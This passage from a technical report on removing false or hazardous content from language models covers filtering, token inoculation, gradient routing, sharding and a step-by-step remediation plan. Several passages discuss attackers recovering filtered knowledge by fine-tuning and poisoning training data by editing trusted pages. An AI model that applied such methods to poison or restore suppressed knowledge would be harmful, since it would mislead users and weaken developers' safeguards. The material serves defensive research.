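Researchers also should not match the groups by selecting claims that happen to have equal accuracy. The selected reliable-tag claims would be unusually weak for their group, partly by chance, and might look stronger when tested again.

A better design varies the number of repetitions within each tag, for example 5, 10, 20 and 40, and plots the steps needed to remove the false answer against its starting probability. If all the tags fall on one curve, starting probability is enough to explain the difference. If reliable-tag claims need more steps at the same starting probability, the tag has probably added some resistance of its own. Repetition could not explain this, because the reliable-tag claims would have needed fewer repetitions to reach that probability. Lu and colleagues compared checkpoints that looked alike but responded differently to the same training,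 which suggests that such a gap is possible.

### What the results would mean

The table lists the results that would support or count against each way a learned priority could delay removal. A supporting result should be absent or much weaker in the comparison model whose tags carried no information.

| Route to persistence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The content starts out stronger | Reliable-tag claims take longer to remove after equal exposure, but not at equal starting strength | Reliable-tag claims start no stronger than the others |
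| Corrections without the mark have less effect | Corrections with the reliable tag work faster, whichever tag the false claim had | The tag on the correction makes no difference |
| The priority outlasts the content | New copies with the reliable tag bring claims back fastest, and the never-exposed control also learns fastest from them | Removed claims return equally fast under every tag |
| The content stays in the weights unused | Relearning half of the claims restores the other half, more so for reliable-tag claims | The other half stays at the level of the never-exposed control |

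The result for corrections would be especially informative if it depended on both the correction's tag and the false claim's tag. If the model simply learned less from corrections with the unreliable tag, they should be slower to remove every false claim, whichever tag the claim had. If these corrections failed only against claims with the reliable tag, the model would probably be storing those claims differently, and the gradient argument alone would not explain the failure.

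If *unreliable*-tag claims return more strongly than reliable-tag ones in the relearning test, that would suggest selective retrieval. It would also count against the idea that marked content is the most likely to remain in the model without showing in its outputs.

Another check is to run gradient ascent on the reliable-tag claims with and without the tag. If the priority works through gradient alignment, removal should be slower without the tag. Equal speed would suggest either that the priority had faded or that it works in some other way.

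A null result would be hard to interpret if the priority was weak, which is possible because the original effect was small. Researchers should therefore report how much the tags changed both learning and removal. A null result might also apply only to fine-tuned content, which is often easier to remove. Researchers could check this with little compute using the small model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained from scratch on the number task, because its training could include the false claims from the beginning.

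## Preparing a model so that content can be removed later

Before training the model, a developer has more options. They can filter the data, mark it, confine chosen subjects to weights that are easy to delete, or divide the training so that only part of it needs repeating. All of these have drawbacks, and most work only for content that the developer can identify in advance, which is hard for something like a false date on a respectable-looking page.

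### Filtering the training data

Filtering has the strongest evidence behind it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a model stays ignorant of a subject filtered out of its training data. The study pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology relevant to weapons. Its filter has two stages. A keyword list passes any document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was over 90% of them. A small classifier can then read the rest and keep the harmless ones. In the main part of pretraining, both filtered models used the keyword list alone, and every document it flagged was removed, about 8% of the total. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

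The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing any options, and their general abilities did not suffer. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing subject, the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. A filtered model is in effect the retrained baseline, so the result shows how slowly a model learns a large technical subject when nothing is left in the weights to recover, though it would learn a single date in far fewer steps.

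O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good training data.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models still answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Filtering has worked less well for toxic text than for scientific facts, possibly because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, its precision is only 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

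The false WHO page would pass any filter of this kind. "1949" is no more suspicious than "1948", and a quality filter might even score the page highly because it looks like an encyclopedia entry. Filtering keeps some content out of the model, but it doesn't address whether marked content is hard to remove, and a page that gets through still has whatever extra influence its format gives it. If learned priorities are strong, a developer should take more care in checking the sources that the model prioritises, because a missed error there does more damage.

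*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing single tokens instead of whole documents, which for the WHO page could mean dropping only the year and keeping the rest. Models trained with such filters could still recognise the filtered subject. After training to refuse medical questions, they refused them at twice the baseline's rate, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents removed struggled to distinguish medical questions from ordinary requests.

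### Marking content and keeping it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take the opposite approach and train the model on the hazardous material. Their two-stage method, *token inoculation*, ties that material to a special token that only the provider can insert.

In the first stage, they continued pretraining existing models on biology papers. They scored each sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and put the token before the 40.5% of sentences that scored highest. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token directly before the answer. For 500 of these questions, the training data also included a version without the token and with a refusal as the answer. The provider leaves the token out in normal use, so a hazardous question should get a refusal.

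The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that a model with 14 billion weights answered correctly. The other questions cover biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

| Training | Hazardous questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusals only | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too much. Token inoculation was more selective, but when the model had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the hazardous questions and also 30% of ordinary virology questions. Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge when the token was present tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54).

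This is selective retrieval by design. The method is meant only to prevent disclosure, and Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who have the weights. It would also be a poor fit for the WHO error, since there is no reason to keep the model able to produce "1949" on request.

### Could a mark help with removal?

Marking training data might still make errors easier to remove later. Suppose the developer puts a private token before every page from one encyclopedia. If a false sentence turns up later and the original page is lost, the developer can put the token before that sentence and run gradient ascent on the two together. If the argument from dot products is right, each step will undo more of the error than it would without the token. Lee and colleagues did not test this use of their token.

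However, a mark can only help in this way if it affects how the model learns. With one token per source, some tokens will go with more useful text than others, and the model may learn to favour them. Using meaningless tokens would not prevent this, since random strings worked just as well as domain names in metadata conditioning. The developer could instead assign tokens to pages at random. The model would then have no reason to favour any of them, but it might also ignore them, as the model in the IML experiment did with tags that carried no information. A token that the model ignores is probably of little use for removing content later.

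Another problem is that attackers can copy a layout, heading or web address that appears in the text, though a private token is harder to copy. When Lee and colleagues typed their token into the question, as a user might, the model's refusal rate rose slightly, from 86% to 89%. When the software that prepares the text did not recognise the typed token and split it into five ordinary pieces, the rate rose to 97%.

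That protects the prompt, but training data is more exposed. If the developer's software adds the token to everything from a trusted site, an attacker who edits a page on that site gets the token added to their text. Adding it only after someone has checked the page would be safer. However, the token would then be an excellent usefulness indicator, so a falsehood that passed the check might influence the model more than before.

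### Confining a subject to removable weights

*Gradient routing* controls where in the network a model learns something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it with a three-part procedure: add extra neurons to the model, train so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes those neurons, then delete them. In the simplest form, each training step on that text becomes

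new weights = old weights − η × mask × gradient

where the mask is 1 for the designated weights and 0 for all others.

The researchers tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, routing those stories removed more knowledge of trees than filtering them out did. But the model also got worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text they routed. A larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, lost some knowledge of virology lastingly after they routed just 20 words and word pieces.

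Shilov and colleagues improved the method by switching the designated weights off during some of the training on text that the model should keep, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, routed the biology articles to the designated weights, and then deleted those weights. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to reach an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model trained on strictly filtered data, with medicine, chemistry and earth science removed as well as biology, needed about the same number, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. The improved method used about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

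The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left behind only as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would in ordinary training, which is less than 1% as many. Once labelled examples have concentrated a subject in the designated weights, unlabelled examples on that subject mostly change those weights too, which Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Absorption resembles IML in that earlier training affects what the model does with later documents that carry no instruction from the developer.

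Absorption depends on the false content being distinguishable from the true. This is harder with the false WHO sentence, which differs from the true one in a single digit, than with Spanish, which differs from English in nearly every word. A developer could route by source and confine all encyclopedia pages to one part of the network, but deleting that part would also remove their true content. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a more flexible design, with small extra modules that the provider can activate or leave out. A module for each doubtful source might be worthwhile, but leaving out a trusted source's module would lose far too much true content.

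### Training a model to forget more easily

Other methods change the training objective. Pan, Ying and colleagues, in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, estimate how far the weights would move if the developer took one example out of the training data:

sensitivity = ‖H⁻¹g‖

Here g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The proposed method, Dual-Aware Training, adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One discourages large differences in sensitivity between examples, and the other a mismatch between how easily the model learns examples and how easily it forgets them. On small image and text classifiers, this made unlearning 3.0 to 3.7 times faster and increased training computation by less than 8%.

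Pan and colleagues conclude that the data easiest to learn are often the hardest to delete, but their measurements don't show this very clearly. Across 60 runs, the correlations between ease of learning and difficulty of forgetting were weak and inconsistent, mostly below 0.2 in size. In one image classifier, examples where the loss curved sharply tended to be both harder to learn and harder to forget, which is the opposite of their conclusion. If that conclusion were generally true, it would support the claim about learned priorities, because a model learns more readily from documents it favours.

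Dual-Aware Training might still weaken a learned priority, since it evens out how far different examples move the weights. But the two tags in the IML experiment differed in how much a definition changed the model's answers, which is a different kind of influence. It is also unclear whether anyone could estimate these sensitivities well in a model with billions of weights.

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, adapt MAML, which prepares a model to learn quickly, so that it prepares a model to forget quickly. The developer first divides the data into *revocable* data, which someone may later ask to have removed, and *stable* data. At each step, the method makes a trial unlearning step on revocable text and then minimises

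−(revocable loss after the trial) + λ₁ × (stable loss after the trial) + λ₂ × (loss on similar text after the trial) + λ₃ × (current loss on all data)

The first term makes forgetting fast, and the second protects everything else. The third encourages the model to forget what is distinctive about the revocable text, such as a password in an email, and to keep what the text has in common with other emails. The fourth keeps the model useful before any content is removed.

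In a test on handwritten digits, the prepared model's accuracy on the class to be forgotten had fallen to 50% when the other models still averaged about 75%. Prepared language models with up to three billion weights also began to forget sooner. After unlearning some emails, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other emails, and the prepared ones recovered less of the forgotten text. Preparation made training take 13.7% longer on average. It worked best when done in the last quarter of training, and later ordinary training partly undid it.

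The larger drawback here is how the method divides data into stable and revocable sets. Duan and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example of data that nobody is likely to revoke. A false encyclopedia entry would therefore be classed as stable, and the second term would train the model to retain it during unlearning. The only sorting error they tested was the opposite one, in which stable data are placed in the revocable set. If models do favour trusted sources, this method could make errors from those sources even harder to remove.

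### Paraphrasing and separating facts

A developer can also change how the training text is written. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, giving some facts in one wording and others in three. Unlearning was harder when only the facts to be forgotten had several wordings, and easier when only the facts to be kept did. Giving every fact several wordings made unlearning more effective overall. Wu and colleagues suspect that varied wording leads the model to store each fact in a more organised way.

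Separating the facts to forget from the facts to keep mattered even more. When a paragraph mixed the two, unlearning mostly removed both at about the same rate, which makes it nearly useless. It worked better when the developers wanted to remove whole paragraphs, or when each fact had its own sentence.

These results come only from fine-tuned models, but they suggest another reason why an error in an encyclopedia might be hard to remove. Encyclopedia paragraphs contain many facts about one subject, so removing a false founding date for the WHO could easily damage the model's recall of its headquarters or first director. A forum post that contains only the false date would not have this problem. This difference could arise without a learned priority, so a comparison of the two sources should put the false claim in paragraphs equally dense with related facts.

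The advice to paraphrase everything and put each fact in its own sentence is practical for a company's fine-tuning data, but rewriting trillions of tokens of pretraining data would be very expensive. Wu and colleagues add that developers often can't predict which facts people will want removed.

### Splitting the data among sub-models

Retraining takes less computation if each document has influenced only part of the system. The standard scheme is SISA (sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation). In *SoK*, Oualha (2025) describes how the developer divides the data into *shards* and trains a separate sub-model on each. The developer splits each shard into slices, trains the sub-model on them one after another, and saves its weights along the way. To answer a question, the system combines the sub-models' outputs, for example by majority vote.

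Suppose there are 20 shards of ten slices, and the false WHO page is in the eighth slice of one shard. The developer loads the weights saved after the seventh slice, drops the page and repeats the last three stages for that sub-model. If all stages take equally long, this takes 1.5% of the original training time. The other 19 sub-models were never trained on the page. A learned priority can't interfere with the removal, because the new weights weren't trained on the page either.

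In experiments by Pan and colleagues on small classifiers, SISA increased training time by 24% to 45% and slightly lowered accuracy. The drawbacks would be much greater for large language models. Each of the 20 sub-models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, though much of these models' capability comes from training one network on an enormous amount of text. Every answer would require running all 20 sub-models, and the developer would have to store up to 200 sets of weights.

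Sharding would also save little retraining if many other pages repeat the error. If 100 pages do and the developer assigned pages to shards at random, nearly all the sub-models will need retraining. Errors from trusted sources are probably copied the most. Grouping pages by topic could help, but then one sub-model would hold most of the system's information about the WHO.

Oualha describes another option, saving the change that each training step makes to the weights and subtracting it later. Unlike gradient ascent, this would reverse the page's original step. But later steps started from weights that the page had influenced, so the removal is inexact. Each saved change is also as large as the model, so a developer could realistically store changes for only a small part of the data.

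### What to do about a false page from a trusted-looking source

Most developers will not have made any of these preparations when they find the false page. The order of the steps below is based on the evidence so far, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Find out when the page entered training, and look for copies.** If it came in during a recent round of fine-tuning and an earlier checkpoint exists, return to the checkpoint and repeat the round without the page and its copies. This works by construction, whatever the model has learned about sources.

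2. **Measure the error before changing anything.** Record the probability of "1949" in several wordings, both in plain questions and below an encyclopedia-style heading, and include questions that depend on the date. Plain questions alone can miss a model's reliance on a mark, as Jia and Wu found for marks in the prompt.

3. **If a correct version exists, try corrective training first.** It gives users the right answer, where unlearning may leave only a gap. Write the corrections as documents and use the date in many different ways. Experiments support both pieces of advice for other kinds of content, and applying them to a wrong date is a modest inference.

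4. **Put the source's marks on some of the corrections, but not all.** The gradient argument suggests that corrections in the favoured format will work faster. If every correction has that format, however, the model may give the right date only when the format is present. Token inoculation relies on exactly this kind of dependence, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that any fixed pattern in training data can have a similar effect. Mixing formats is an untested compromise. A developer can check it cheaply by training one copy of the model on marked corrections, one on unmarked corrections and one on both.

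5. **If no correct version exists, or the corrections fail, use unlearning.** Keep the false page's layout and address in the forget set, which is an inference from the same argument. Put true statements from the same page in the retain set, because the results on crowded paragraphs suggest that these are most at risk. CIR has the best test results of the unlearning methods described earlier. If outsiders will get the weights, consider a method such as UNDO afterwards.

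6. **Let a relearning test decide.** Train one copy of the corrected model on encyclopedia entries that don't mention the WHO. If "1949" returns, the removal has failed. Experiments on benign relearning support this part directly.

The second half of the test needs a comparison to distinguish surviving content from a learned priority. Few developers can afford a retrained baseline, so they could use *control errors*, which are wrong founding dates the model has never seen for similar organisations. The true dates should be about as well known as the WHO's, and the model should get the same corrective training on them. The developer then trains another copy of the model on the false WHO page and on equally long false pages about the other organisations, all in the same format. If the model learns "1949" clearly faster than the control errors, some of the old content probably survived. If it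 learns them all equally fast, the content has probably gone, even if the model learns them all quickly because it favours the format.

This use of control errors is inferred from the never-exposed control in the two-tag design. A result based on one date will be noisy, so the developer should include any other errors from the same source and repeat the test with different controls. They should also rerun the first half of the test after each later round of training, because forgotten facts have returned during training on unrelated text.
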